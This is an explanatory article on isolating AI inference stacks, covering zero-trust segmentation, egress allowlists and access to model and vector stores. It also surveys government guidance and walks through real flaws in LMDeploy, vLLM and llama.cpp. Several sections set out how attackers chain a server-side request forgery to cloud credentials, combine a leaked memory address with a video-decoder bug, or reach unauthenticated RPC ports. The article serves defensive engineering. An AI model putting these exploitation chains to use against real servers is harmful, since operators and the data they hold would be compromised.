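# Security of AI inference stacks: outbound traffic, access to model and embedding stores, and network segmentation

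## What an AI inference stack is and what isolating it means

AI inference means running a trained model to answer requests, as opposed to training it. An inference stack is the set of services this requires, from the gateway that receives requests to the storage that holds the model's files. To isolate the stack, its operator decides which connections each service may open, which it may accept, and who may read its data, then blocks everything else. Companies have long done much the same for ordinary web applications, but an inference stack adds new data stores to protect, and some of its servers come with almost no access checks of their own.

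### One request through a small stack

In an invented example, a manufacturing company has an assistant that answers questions from internal documents. A buyer in the purchasing department asks what a certain supplier owes if a delivery arrives two weeks late. The answer is in a confidential contract.

The question arrives at the **application**, the web page and the program behind it, which checks the buyer's login and keeps the conversation history. The application passes the question to the **AI gateway**, a proxy between applications and models. The gateway holds the keys to paid outside models and routes each request. It sends the question to the **embedding model**, a small model that turns text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The application uses the question's embedding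 to search the **vector database**, which stores an embedding for every passage in the company's documents, usually alongside the passage itself. The search returns the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, including two clauses of the supplier's contract.

The application then combines the question and the passages into a single prompt and sends it to the gateway. Fetching documents and giving them to the model with the question is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Most prompts then go to the company's own **inference server**, the program that loads a model onto graphics processors and runs it. At startup, the server reads the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from the **model store**. A few prompts, of a kind the company has cleared for this, go over the internet to an **outside provider**. Either way, the answer returns through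 the gateway to the buyer. Separately, an **ingestion job** goes through the document archive each night, splits new files into passages, obtains an embedding for each passage and writes the passages and embeddings to the vector database.

Commercial stacks have the same basic structure with more layers. In Intel's *Network Architecture*, a guide to the company's enterprise AI software, an outside request passes through a firewall, a load balancer and a gateway that decrypts the traffic and checks a signed token before reaching the inference server.

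Almost every component on this route holds something worth stealing. The gateway handles every prompt and holds a provider key, which a thief could use to buy model time at the company's expense. The vector database amounts to a second copy of the document archive. Anyone who copies the weights from the model store can run the model. The weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns if it trained the model itself, but they may be worth nothing to a thief if anyone can download the model.

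An intruder can do three kinds of harm, and a rule that stops one may not stop another. The first is sending data, such as contract clauses, prompts, keys or weights, to a machine the attacker controls. Limits on outbound connections address this. The second is using one captured service to reach others, which security engineers call lateral movement. Rules on traffic between services matter here, because at first no data need leave the network. The third is stealing computing time. An attacker who finds an inference server open to the internet can send it prompts and read the replies. Checking who is calling prevents this, but outbound rules don't, because the server is only replying to incoming requests. Someone who copies a provider key can use it from another network, where the company's firewalls have no effect.

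### Zero trust

The traditional defence guards the edge of a company's network and lets the systems inside communicate freely, so an attacker who gets in can reach the others. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207, sets out the alternative. It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner regards as already compromised. Every request needs authentication (who is asking?) and authorisation (may they have this?), wherever it comes from.

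In Rose and colleagues' model, a policy decision point checks each request against the rules, and a policy enforcement point opens or refuses the connection. Behind the enforcement point is an implicit trust zone, which they compare to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted. The enforcement point can't control what happens beyond it, so the zone should be as small as possible. With a single firewall around the purchasing assistant, the provider keys, the contracts and the inference server are all in one trust zone. With an enforcement point in front of each service, an intruder who captures the inference server gets only that server and whatever its permissions allow.

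Two of the guideline's seven tenets matter most for a stack like this: location on the company's own network is not grounds for trust, and permission to use one resource does not grant access to another. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation may not be able to implement every tenet in full. They also exclude anonymous public services, because a company cannot impose its internal policies on anonymous users. A chatbot open to the whole internet is therefore partly outside the guideline's scope where the public connects to it, but the services behind it are still covered.

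SP 800-207 dates from 2020 and may not suit AI systems well. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a preprint, correctly points out that SP 800-207 never mentions model files, the origin of training data or attacks on a running model, and proposes separate layers of trust for data, the model supply chain, the pipeline and inference. The omission matters less for network isolation than it might seem, because Rose and colleagues count every data source and computing service as a resource, which includes vector databases and buckets of model weights. Their guideline doesn't help tell a sound model file from a tampered one, or a hostile prompt from an honest one. It is still the common reference, and NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, builds on it in its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026).

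### Turning the principle into rules

Least privilege means giving each user or service only the access its task requires. The application needs to read the vector database but not write to it, while the ingestion job needs to write to it but has little need to read it. In *Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends separate identities for model serving, data ingestion and management of the vector database, so that an attacker who steals one credential does not also get the others.

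Segmentation applies the same idea to the network by dividing it so that each service can reach only the others it needs. Traffic entering a service or network is called ingress, and traffic leaving it is called egress. Traffic that crosses the network's outer edge is also called north-south, while traffic between services inside the network is called east-west. A firewall at the edge controls only north-south traffic, so it doesn't stop an intruder from moving from the inference server to the vector database.

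The safest starting point for traffic in either direction is default deny, a rule that blocks every connection except those on an explicit allowlist. A denylist, which blocks only known bad destinations, fails when an attacker uses a destination that nobody has listed.

Network addresses are a poor way to identify the services on an allowlist. NIST's *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications in Multi-Location Environments* (2023), a companion to SP 800-207, explains that cloud platforms keep moving programs between machines, and that proxies and load balancers hide the caller's original address. The remedy is workload identity, a credential that proves which program is making a request, whatever its address. In practice, each side usually presents its own short-lived certificate when a connection opens. Because checking every request would slow the application too much, NIST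 accepts a check at each new connection and advises against long-lived connections. A strict configuration ends them after 15 to 30 minutes.

Identity also permits finer rules. An address rule might let one group of machines call another on a given port, while an identity rule can let only the application call the vector database, and only to read. NIST still recommends using both, because some regulations require network rules and because where a request comes from is useful evidence of risk, though not proof. It advises keeping the network rules coarse and stable and putting the detail, which changes often, into the identity rules.

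Inference servers need this outside help more than most software. According to the security guide of vLLM, a widely used inference server, the component that links several machines running one model sends its messages unencrypted, includes no authorisation "for performance reasons" and accepts connections from anywhere. The guide tells operators to put those machines on a dedicated, isolated network. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, which covers another inference server, says the server provides neither access restrictions nor encryption on its own interfaces, and recommends placing a proxy in front of it that provides both. Anyone who can open a connection to such a server can use it, so the network rules have to keep unauthorised users out.

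### What each service needs to reach

Applied to the purchasing assistant, default deny produces a short list.

| Service | What it holds | Accepts connections from | Opens connections to | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Logins, conversation history | Employees' browsers | AI gateway, vector database, company login service | None |
| AI gateway | Provider keys, prompts in transit | Application, ingestion job | Embedding model, inference server, outside provider | The approved provider only |
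| Embedding model | Its own weights, texts in transit | AI gateway | Model store, at start-up | None |
| Vector database | Embeddings and document passages | Application (read), ingestion job (write) | Nothing | None |
| Inference server | Weights and current prompts, in memory | AI gateway | Model store, at start-up | None |
| Model store | Weights of every model in use | Embedding model and inference server (read), staff who release models (write) | Nothing | None |
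| Ingestion job | Documents in transit | Nothing | Document archive, AI gateway, vector database | None |

Every service also sends entries to a log collector and looks up names in the company's internal directory. Only one of the seven services needs internet access, and only to a single destination.

The row for the inference server is strict because the server needs no outbound permission to answer requests. Once the weights are in memory, producing an answer is arithmetic. The reply goes back over the connection that the gateway opened, and an ordinary firewall treats it as part of that connection. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), a security company's account of an attack on an inference server (the title is the flaw's catalogue number), likewise recommends that such machines reach only model storage and logging.

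There are exceptions. A model too large for one machine runs on several, which must exchange data constantly. A server that crashes, or a second copy that starts up under heavy load, needs the model store again, so most operators will leave that connection open permanently. Some servers also accept the web address of a picture in a prompt and fetch the picture themselves, which seems to require access to the whole internet. If the application fetched the picture and sent it as data instead, the inference server's list of allowed connections would stay short.

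Most of the work in using such a table is drawing it up. NIST observes that organisations often do not know all the legitimate calls between their own services, and suggests recording current traffic and deriving the rules from that. This works, but a recording made after a break-in will include the intruder's connections along with the normal ones.

### Server-side request forgery and the metadata service

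Attackers can also exploit picture fetching through server-side request forgery (SSRF), one of the most common attacks on these systems, in which an attacker tricks a server into making a request on the attacker's behalf. MITRE's *CWE-918*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a server that retrieves the contents of a web address it receives without making sure that it should be contacting that destination. If an inference server fetches any address it receives, someone outside the company who cannot connect to the vector database directly can submit an internal address in place of a picture's. The request then comes from inside the network, so the outer firewall does not block it. MITRE labels the weakness "often prevalent" in AI products and gives that label to no other technology in the entry. Image loaders, tools that let a model open web pages, and programs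 that collect documents for retrieval all routinely fetch content from addresses.

LMDeploy, an inference server from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a flaw of this kind in its image loader. Sysdig ran a vulnerable copy as a honeypot, a decoy that records what attackers do. The first attempt to exploit the flaw came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the warning appeared in GitHub's main list of security advisories in April 2026. Over eight minutes, the attacker used the image loader to look for a cache, a database and an administration page on the same machine, and to test whether the server could reach an address on the open internet. Nobody had published attack code by then, so Sysdig concludes that the text of the warning gave enough detail to build an attack.

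Sysdig's half-day between warning and attack leaves out three earlier days when the warning was already on LMDeploy's own project page, where its developers had posted it. Sysdig excludes those days because such pages are hard to search, but an attacker watching the project had three and a half days. A decoy also records only what an attacker tried, so it can't show what anyone lost. Even three and a half days is less time than many companies take to install an update, and blocking outbound traffic protects a server in the meantime.

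The attacker's first request went to the metadata service, an internal cloud address from which a machine obtains its own cloud credentials. In Amazon's cloud, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), any program on a rented machine can query one fixed address and receive, among other things, temporary credentials for whatever role the owner has attached to that machine. Programmers therefore don't have to store passwords in their code, but a server that fetches any address on request may fetch its own credentials and return them to the attacker. The attacker can then use the cloud account directly, with all the machine's permissions. According to Sysdig, machines with graphics processors tend to have broad permissions, covering model files, training data and often a way into other accounts.

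Enforcing the second version of the metadata service, which AWS introduced in 2019, helps here. A program must then first obtain a session token, using a type of request that a simple fetching flaw like LMDeploy's cannot produce. A firewall at the network's edge does not help, because the metadata service runs locally on each machine. Sysdig rates enforcing the second version as the most worthwhile single control against such bugs. Adoption has been slow. Six years after the launch, Tafani-Dereeper (2025) reported in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that half of the machines in Amazon's cloud enforced it, and that older machines lagged. Owners can also switch the service off if the inference server has another way to prove its identity to the model store.

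MITRE recommends an allowlist of destinations as a general defense against request forgery, either in the program's code or in the network. For software that must be able to connect anywhere, it can offer only a denylist of internal addresses, which it rates as moderately effective because attackers often find ways around it. An inference server with two legitimate destinations can use an allowlist with little effort.

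### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

The flaw in LMDeploy is numbered CVE-2026-33626. The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed security flaw, so that different people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The number consists of a year and a serial number and doesn't indicate how serious the flaw is.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and anything above that is critical. The Hacker News (2026) reports a score of 7.5 for LMDeploy's flaw, which makes it high. NIST, which adds scores to the records in the US National Vulnerability Database, uses two versions of CVSS side by side, and the same flaw can score differently under each.

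A published severity score normally rates the flaw itself, not the installation around it or how soon someone will attack. If a server has open outbound access, the old metadata service and a cloud role with broad permissions, an attacker could use the LMDeploy flaw, scored 7.5, to take over a company's whole cloud account. The same flaw gives an attacker very little on a server that enforces the newer metadata service and can reach only its model store and log collector.

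## What government guidance asks of AI deployments

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (NSA, 2024) gives official advice on isolating an AI deployment. NSA issued it in April 2024 with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It was the first release from NSA's AI Security Center, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA offers advice to strengthen AI system security*. It expands the deployment chapters of guidelines that the UK agency and its partners issued in 2023.

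The agencies' advice is for organisations that run someone else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. It excludes organisations that only use an AI system run by others, so for the purchasing assistant it covers the company's inference server but not the outside provider's. The advice is voluntary. NSA (2024) announced it as support for defence contractors and owners of US national security systems, and the agencies note that their practices may not suit every environment.

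### Boundaries, firewalls and weights in the 2024 guidance

The agencies ask an operator to identify its network's security boundaries and how the AI system fits inside them, then to protect the boundary between the AI system and everything else. The system's developer should supply a threat model, which describes the likely attacks, and the operator should use it to look for blind spots. The operator decides whether to draw one boundary around the whole stack or one around each service, though the agencies also recommend zero trust, which favours a boundary around each service.

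The guidance's only advice on firewalls is "configuring firewalls with allow lists". It doesn't specify whether the list governs incoming connections, outgoing ones or both. It recommends that operators be able to disconnect all inbound connections to a model during a major incident. It doesn't recommend the same for outbound connections, which an intruder already inside would use to send the contracts out.

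In the same passage, the agencies recommend running models inside hardened containers or virtual machines. A container isolates a program from others on the same machine, but they all share the machine's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system and usually isolates the program more strongly. Neither limits where the program can connect unless the operator adds firewall rules.

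The agencies are much more specific about model weights, which they call "the essence of the AI system". They say only a set of privileged users should have access, under two-person control, so nobody can open or change the files alone. They tell operators to "aggressively isolate" the storage, for example in a protected vault, in a separate and highly restricted network zone, or with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for encryption keys. Few such modules could hold a large model, so in practice an operator would encrypt the weights and keep the key in the module. The agencies also recommend this.

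Two-person control works for staff releasing a new model. It is impractical for an inference server, which reads the weights whenever it restarts, and that can happen at any hour. The agencies don't discuss this problem. A sensible reading is that two people must approve any human access to the weights, while the server gets its own workload identity with read-only access.

### Later guidance from the US and its allies

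NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), another joint sheet, followed on 22 May 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) lists its three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, a gradual change in incoming data that makes a model less accurate. All three concern whether operators can rely on their data, not where the data might go. This sheet is also voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

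The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published the allied paper on supply chains, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), on its own in October 2025. In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) released a revision with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The trade publication TechInformed reports that the revision calls for a registry of verified model versions and for software that runs with least privilege. It also suggests contract terms for outside services, such as a ban on training with the customer's data and a right to audit. Those terms matter for the purchasing assistant's outside provider because the company's firewall can't protect a prompt after it leaves the company's network. The paper is advisory, as is the joint sheet on AI agents that NSA (2026) and its partners released on 30 April.

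NIST has two projects under way, and neither has produced a final document. The first adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to AI through a series of overlays, each of which selects controls and explains how to apply them to one kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, the kind that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. It planned a full draft by the third quarter of the US fiscal year, which ended in June, and final versions of the whole series in 2027. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and lists no text later than the January outline, so the draft appears to be late. (The new name follows a September executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial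 Intelligence".) The overlay for generative AI, which would fit the purchasing assistant best, comes later in the planned order.

The second project is a profile that applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to AI. The preliminary draft (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) was open for comment from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May, and the project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives its status as "Reviewing Comments".

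### The EU code and the law behind it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of these documents backed by a law with fines. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of the code's three chapters, dates from July 2025 and covers models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models on the market. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. The chapter applies to providers of these models, so the manufacturer with the purchasing assistant has no duties under it, though the manufacturer's outside provider may.

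Signing the code is voluntary, and companies must meet their duties under the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission does not treat adherence to the code as conclusive evidence of compliance, but signatories gain some predictability because it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code.

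Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, among other subjects, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

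### Four questions, three documents

The sheets on data and supply chains mainly cover what enters an AI system, and the NIST profile mainly covers broad outcomes. The other three documents prescribe controls relevant to isolation, but differ a good deal in what they cover.

| | NSA and partners, 2024 | NIST overlay outline, 2026 | European Commission, EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound traffic | Firewalls with allowlists, direction not given | Prevent exfiltration and test for it | Limits on the rate of output, sandboxes around models |
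| Model stores | Two-person control, isolated storage, encryption | Separate identities, each limited to specific model files | Registry of all copies, 256-bit encryption, access checks every six months |
| Embedding stores | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Segmentation | Protected boundary around the AI system, containers or virtual machines | "System partitioning" proposed, without detail | Zero trust, separate guest network |

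The EU code has the most specific requirements for model stores. An auditor could ask a provider for its registry of every device that holds the weights, copy a file to an unmanaged device to see whether this triggers an alert, and check when the list of people and programs with access was last reviewed. The code also calls for weights to be decrypted only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. These measures cover weights that the provider has not released, and a model less capable than one anybody can download is exempt. The 2024 guidance has no such exemption, so read literally, it calls for two-person control even on a file that is free on the internet. Restricting who can change that file still makes sense because a tampered copy could do harm, but there is little point in restricting who can read it.

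Even the code is vague in places. It calls for "output rate limiting" without giving a rate. It calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted during processing, only "as appropriate". Each provider also decides which attackers its defences should withstand.

All three are vague about outbound traffic. The notes in the outline for NIST's "Prevent Exfiltration" control mostly concern attackers who extract training data or details of the model by querying it. NIST calls for tests but lets the operator decide how often to run them. It also assumes that the organisation already applies the moderate baseline, the standard set of controls in NIST's general catalogue for systems where a breach would do serious harm. That baseline requires network traffic in both directions to be denied by default. The official outbound rule that an auditor can check is therefore in the general catalogue,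 which US federal agencies already have to apply, rather than in the text written for AI.

The guidance also gives little detail on segmentation. The only separation the code specifies within an office network is between guests and the work network, and the NIST outline has just a heading on the subject. NIST is more useful on identity. It suggests that inference services, training pipelines and monitoring agents each have a unique identity, with accounts restricted to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. An auditor can check this by listing the accounts and trying to read a forbidden file with each.

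The lack of guidance on embeddings is the largest gap for a company like the manufacturer, whose contracts are in the vector database. If it took its priorities from the 2024 guidance, it would guard its model weights closely but could leave that database open to every service on the network. NIST's phrase "specific datasets" can be read to include a vector database. In its original paper, the Australian Cyber Security Centre warned that training data is often stored in one place and advised operators to take this concentration into account, and the same reasoning applies to a searchable copy of an archive. But operators have to make these connections themselves. NIST may fill the gap in its outline when it drafts its generative AI overlay, where retrieval fits better.

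### Principles that last and rules that can be checked

General wording outlasts products. The 2024 guidance appeared two years before the flaw in LMDeploy's image loader, yet an operator who had applied its five-word advice on firewalls to outgoing connections would have blocked the attacker's attempt to reach the open internet. Specific numbers tend to become outdated sooner. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but the chairs of the code's security chapter warned in 2025 that it might cover hundreds within a few years. General wording also lets one document serve very different organisations, as Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* points out about NIST's draft profile.

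The 2024 guidance on firewalls leaves operators to guess which connections to restrict. Suppose two companies run the same flawed inference server behind a firewall with an allowlist. One company lists who may connect to the server but lets the server connect to anything. The other also lists the destinations the server may connect to. Both can report that they followed the guidance, but only the second has done anything to stop a compromised server from sending data out.

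Abaya, writing on the blog of the technology company Pellera, complains that guidance on AI security "can be abstract or fragmented". A company blog is weak evidence, but NIST seems to have heard something similar. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the August 2025 announcement launching the overlay project, attributes NIST's plan for "implementation-focused guidelines" to workshop feedback.

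The format of the EU code's security list offers a way to have both. Each entry pairs an objective with a measure for achieving it, and a provider may substitute another measure if it justifies the change to the Commission's AI Office. The objective can therefore stay when a measure goes out of date. An outbound rule in this form might set the objective that the inference server can reach only its model store and log collector. A tester would check this by trying to connect from the server to an outside address, then confirming that the attempt failed and was logged. Such a rule names no product and takes a few minutes to test, but none of the three documents in the table contains one.

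## Flaws in inference servers: vLLM and llama.cpp

The flaw in LMDeploy let an attacker choose which addresses an inference server contacted. Some flaws in other inference servers are worse because they let an attacker run commands on the server. Two recent ones are in vLLM. An attacker exploits one by sending a video and the other by sending a list of numbers in place of a text prompt. A third, in llama.cpp, is open to anyone who can reach a port meant only for the operator's own machines. None of the three requires a tampered model file, which other attacks use to run code when the server loads it.

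### A leaked memory address and a video decoder

CVE-2026-22778 became public on 2 February 2026 and affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. Its CVSS score is 9.8, according to Lutra Security's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), a copy of the official record. An attacker has to combine two bugs to exploit it.

The first bug exposed an address in the server's memory. If someone sent vLLM a file that was not a valid image, the image library PIL raised an error, and vLLM returned the error text, which included the address, to the sender. Operating systems load programs at unpredictable places in memory, a defence known as address space layout randomisation. An attacker who can overwrite some memory therefore doesn't know which address to target, and a wrong guess will probably crash the program. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD),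 the leaked address cuts the possibilities from 4 billion to about eight.

The second bug is in FFmpeg, a media library that vLLM uses through another library to decode video. OX Security explains in *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* that FFmpeg's decoder for the JPEG 2000 image format relied on a file's description of its colour data without checking that the data fitted the memory set aside for it. A hostile video could therefore overwrite neighbouring memory. Once the leak had revealed roughly where things were in memory, one media request could be enough to make the server run an attacker's command.

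Only servers running a model that accepts video are vulnerable, according to the project's advisory, which GitLab reproduces. OX Security's claim of "millions" is therefore doubtful. Its only supporting figure is vLLM's 3 million monthly downloads, which include repeat installations, and it doesn't estimate how many servers run a model that accepts video. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), includes an assessment from the day after publication that nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw but that attackers could automate the attack. The assessment doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw later.

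The fix took more than one attempt. In July 2026, the researcher Kai Aizen reported that vLLM still leaked addresses through its Anthropic-compatible interface, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws. The remaining leak scored only 5.3, since an address is of little use without a second bug. Companies that get vLLM inside another product also depend on that product's supplier for updates. Red Hat was still adding affected products and updates to the NVD record on 29 June, almost five months after publication.

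### What an intruder gets

An intruder who can run commands as the inference server has everything the server has. If the flawed server belonged to the purchasing assistant, this would include the credential for reading the model store and any cloud credentials from the metadata service. The second version of that service would have stopped the LMDeploy attacker, but it doesn't help much here because a program running on the machine can usually request a session token.

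The model's weights are already in memory, and often on disk. The intruder can also read every incoming prompt, including the passages the application has added. The intruder could therefore read the clauses of the supplier's contract without connecting to the vector database. The intruder could also change the answers, for example to tell the buyer that the supplier owes nothing.

An intruder who controls the server may also be able to connect to services that would refuse connections from outside. Under the strict rules in the purchasing assistant's table, the intruder could reach the model store, the log collector and the internal directory. On a flat network, where every machine can reach every other, the intruder could try the document archive and the vector database directly.

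### Prompts sent as numbers

CVE-2025-62164, which NVD published in November 2025, is a flaw in how vLLM read embeddings sent by callers. A language model first converts each word or part of a word in a prompt into an embedding. vLLM can let callers send ready-made embeddings instead, which is useful for some specialised applications. These are different from the embeddings in a vector database, which represent whole passages.

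The numbers can arrive in a compressed form that lists only the non-zero values and their positions. To expand the list, the server reserves memory for the full table and writes each value at its position. If a position is outside the table, the server writes into memory that belongs to something else. As Underhill (2025) explains in *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution*, the PyTorch library used to check the positions, but version 2.8.0 turned the check off by default and vLLM did not turn it back on.

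The flaw affects versions from 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.11.1, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025). It can crash a server, and the project says it could potentially let an attacker run code. The project's advisory for the video flaw, by contrast, includes an example of how an attacker could run code.

This flaw scores 8.8, just below critical. Its detailed ratings differ from those of the vLLM video flaw only in that an attacker needs low privileges, such as an ordinary user's access, instead of none. But Underhill writes that an attacker needs no prior access. Either can be right, because vLLM requires a key only if the operator sets one. In the purchasing assistant, the buyer types text into a web page and can't send embeddings, but a developer with direct access to the gateway might be able to.

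### Unauthenticated channels between machines

llama.cpp can split a model that is too large for one machine across several. The main program sends parts of the calculation to the others, each of which runs an RPC server. RPC stands for remote procedure call, a way for one machine to have another carry out a task and return the result. Much of the work consists of writing blocks of numbers into memory and copying them, so the RPC server has to check that every instruction stays within the right block.

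In CVE-2026-137567, it skipped that check when the block was empty. An attacker could then write elsewhere in memory, crash the server or possibly run code. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw on 26 November 2026, two days after the project released the fix. Builds b11450 to b12657 are vulnerable only on machines that run the optional RPC server. Faisal gives a CVSS score of 9.8, and ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives 9.3 under a newer version of CVSS. Faisal found no reports of exploitation and no public attack code.

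The RPC server has no authentication, so anyone who can connect to its port can attempt the attack. At least six other flaws in the server became public between April and October 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes one from April that also scored 9.8 and also arose because a zero value made the server skip a check. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes one from August that let attackers run code. vuln.today's *Llama Cpp*, a list of the program's flaws, includes the other four. Three of those four only allow an attacker to crash the server. The project had released no fix for one of the three, and its system had automatically closed the report after a period of inactivity.

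llama.cpp's developers had warned people. Their documentation calls the RPC feature a proof of concept, "fragile and insecure", and tells users never to run it on an open network, as Faisal notes. vLLM's security guide likewise relies on operators to isolate the machines that share a model. The developers even left one flaw in the traffic between those machines unfixed, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*. The fix would have meant extensive changes to an older engine that vLLM no longer used by default, so they advised users to secure the network instead.

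The usual reason given for leaving these channels unprotected is speed. Machines that share a model exchange data for every word they produce, and encrypting all of it would slow them down. Speed is a weaker reason to leave out authentication, because the machines could check each other once, when the connection opens, and then exchange data at full speed. More likely, developers built these channels for clusters where one team controlled every machine, and relied on the firewall to keep outsiders out.

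An operator can follow the advice about private networks and still leave a port open. One vLLM channel had a setting for the private address it should use, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* explains that PyTorch ignored the setting and accepted connections on all of the machine's network interfaces, including any that faced the internet. An operator would have had to test the port from another machine to notice. A firewall rule outside the program would have blocked those connections anyway.

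The same weakness also affects programs that work alongside inference servers, such as LMCache, which stores a model's intermediate results for servers to reuse. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that anyone who could reach one of LMCache's internal channels could run code, if the operator had exposed that channel to other machines. No fix was available at the time, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists only versions before 0.5.6 as vulnerable, so a fix evidently followed.

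### Which controls keep an attacker out

The same four controls work differently against each flaw.

| Control | Video flaw in vLLM | Prompt-embedding flaw in vLLM | RPC flaw in llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the fix | Stops entry | Stops entry | Stops entry |
| Authentication | Stops outsiders only if a proxy checks every route | Stops outsiders, not authorised users | Would stop outsiders, but the RPC server has none |
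| Closed ports | Stops direct attacks, not a video that the application passes on | Stops direct attacks, not embeddings that the gateway passes on | Stops every machine except those allowed to connect |
| Blocked egress | Stops the server fetching a hostile video, not one sent as data; otherwise limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |

Installing the fix works against all three, but only once a fix exists, and the new version may already contain the next flaw. Build b11865 of llama.cpp fixed a critical RPC flaw in October but is among the builds affected by November's. Operators who updated vLLM to 0.14.1 and stayed there would have been exposed to a later flaw that let unauthenticated users exhaust the server's memory. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) lists versions 0.10.2 through 0.24.x as affected. A rule that lets only the main machine connect to the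 RPC port would have kept outsiders from reaching any of the seven RPC flaws, including the one with no fix.

According to vLLM's advisory, an attacker could reach the video flaw through one of the server's routes before any authentication, so operators who had set a key may have wrongly thought they were safe. A proxy that checks the caller on every route would have kept out unauthorized users, but a legitimate user could still have submitted a malicious video.

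Blocking egress can prevent entry in the attack that Corgea's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* outlines, where vLLM fetches a hostile video from an address in the request. A server that can reach only its model store and log collector can't fetch it. But the video still reaches the decoder if the application downloads media and passes it to the server as data, which is otherwise a sensible way to keep the server's allowlist short. The application would then have to check or convert the file first, preferably in an isolated process, because the checking program may also have bugs. The purchasing assistant could avoid the problem by using a model that doesn't accept video.

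After a break-in, blocking egress prevents the server from downloading more attack tools or sending the weights straight to the attacker's machine. But an intruder who can still send prompts can make the compromised server put stolen text in its replies, which leave through the gateway like any other answer. Contract clauses would fit easily in a few replies, while a large model's weights would take a very long time to send this way.

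### How many servers strangers can reach

Several security companies have scanned the internet for AI servers, and most of their counts are of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine, but its interface requires no login, so an owner who changes one setting to make it reachable from elsewhere may open it to everyone. Strangers can then run the models at the owner's expense, copy them, or add new ones (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*).

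The largest count comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr looked for telling host names on behalf of the security company Intruder, then sent the Ollama servers the word "Hello". Cornelißen reports a scan by the security company Rapid7, and Hinton's *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (2026) reports a broader count by Censys.

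| Scan | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Repeated scans for Ollama over 293 days | 175,108 hosts | 36% appeared only once |
| insecurestack, April 2026 | One Shodan search for Ollama | Over 25,000 hosts | Depends on what Shodan recognises |
| Marr | Host names such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm" | 1,652 of more than 5,200 Ollama servers answered without a login | Misses servers with other names |
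| Censys, July 2026 (Hinton) | Scan of all public IPv4 addresses | 267,915 servers with AI-related software | 113,926 of them run n8n, an automation tool |
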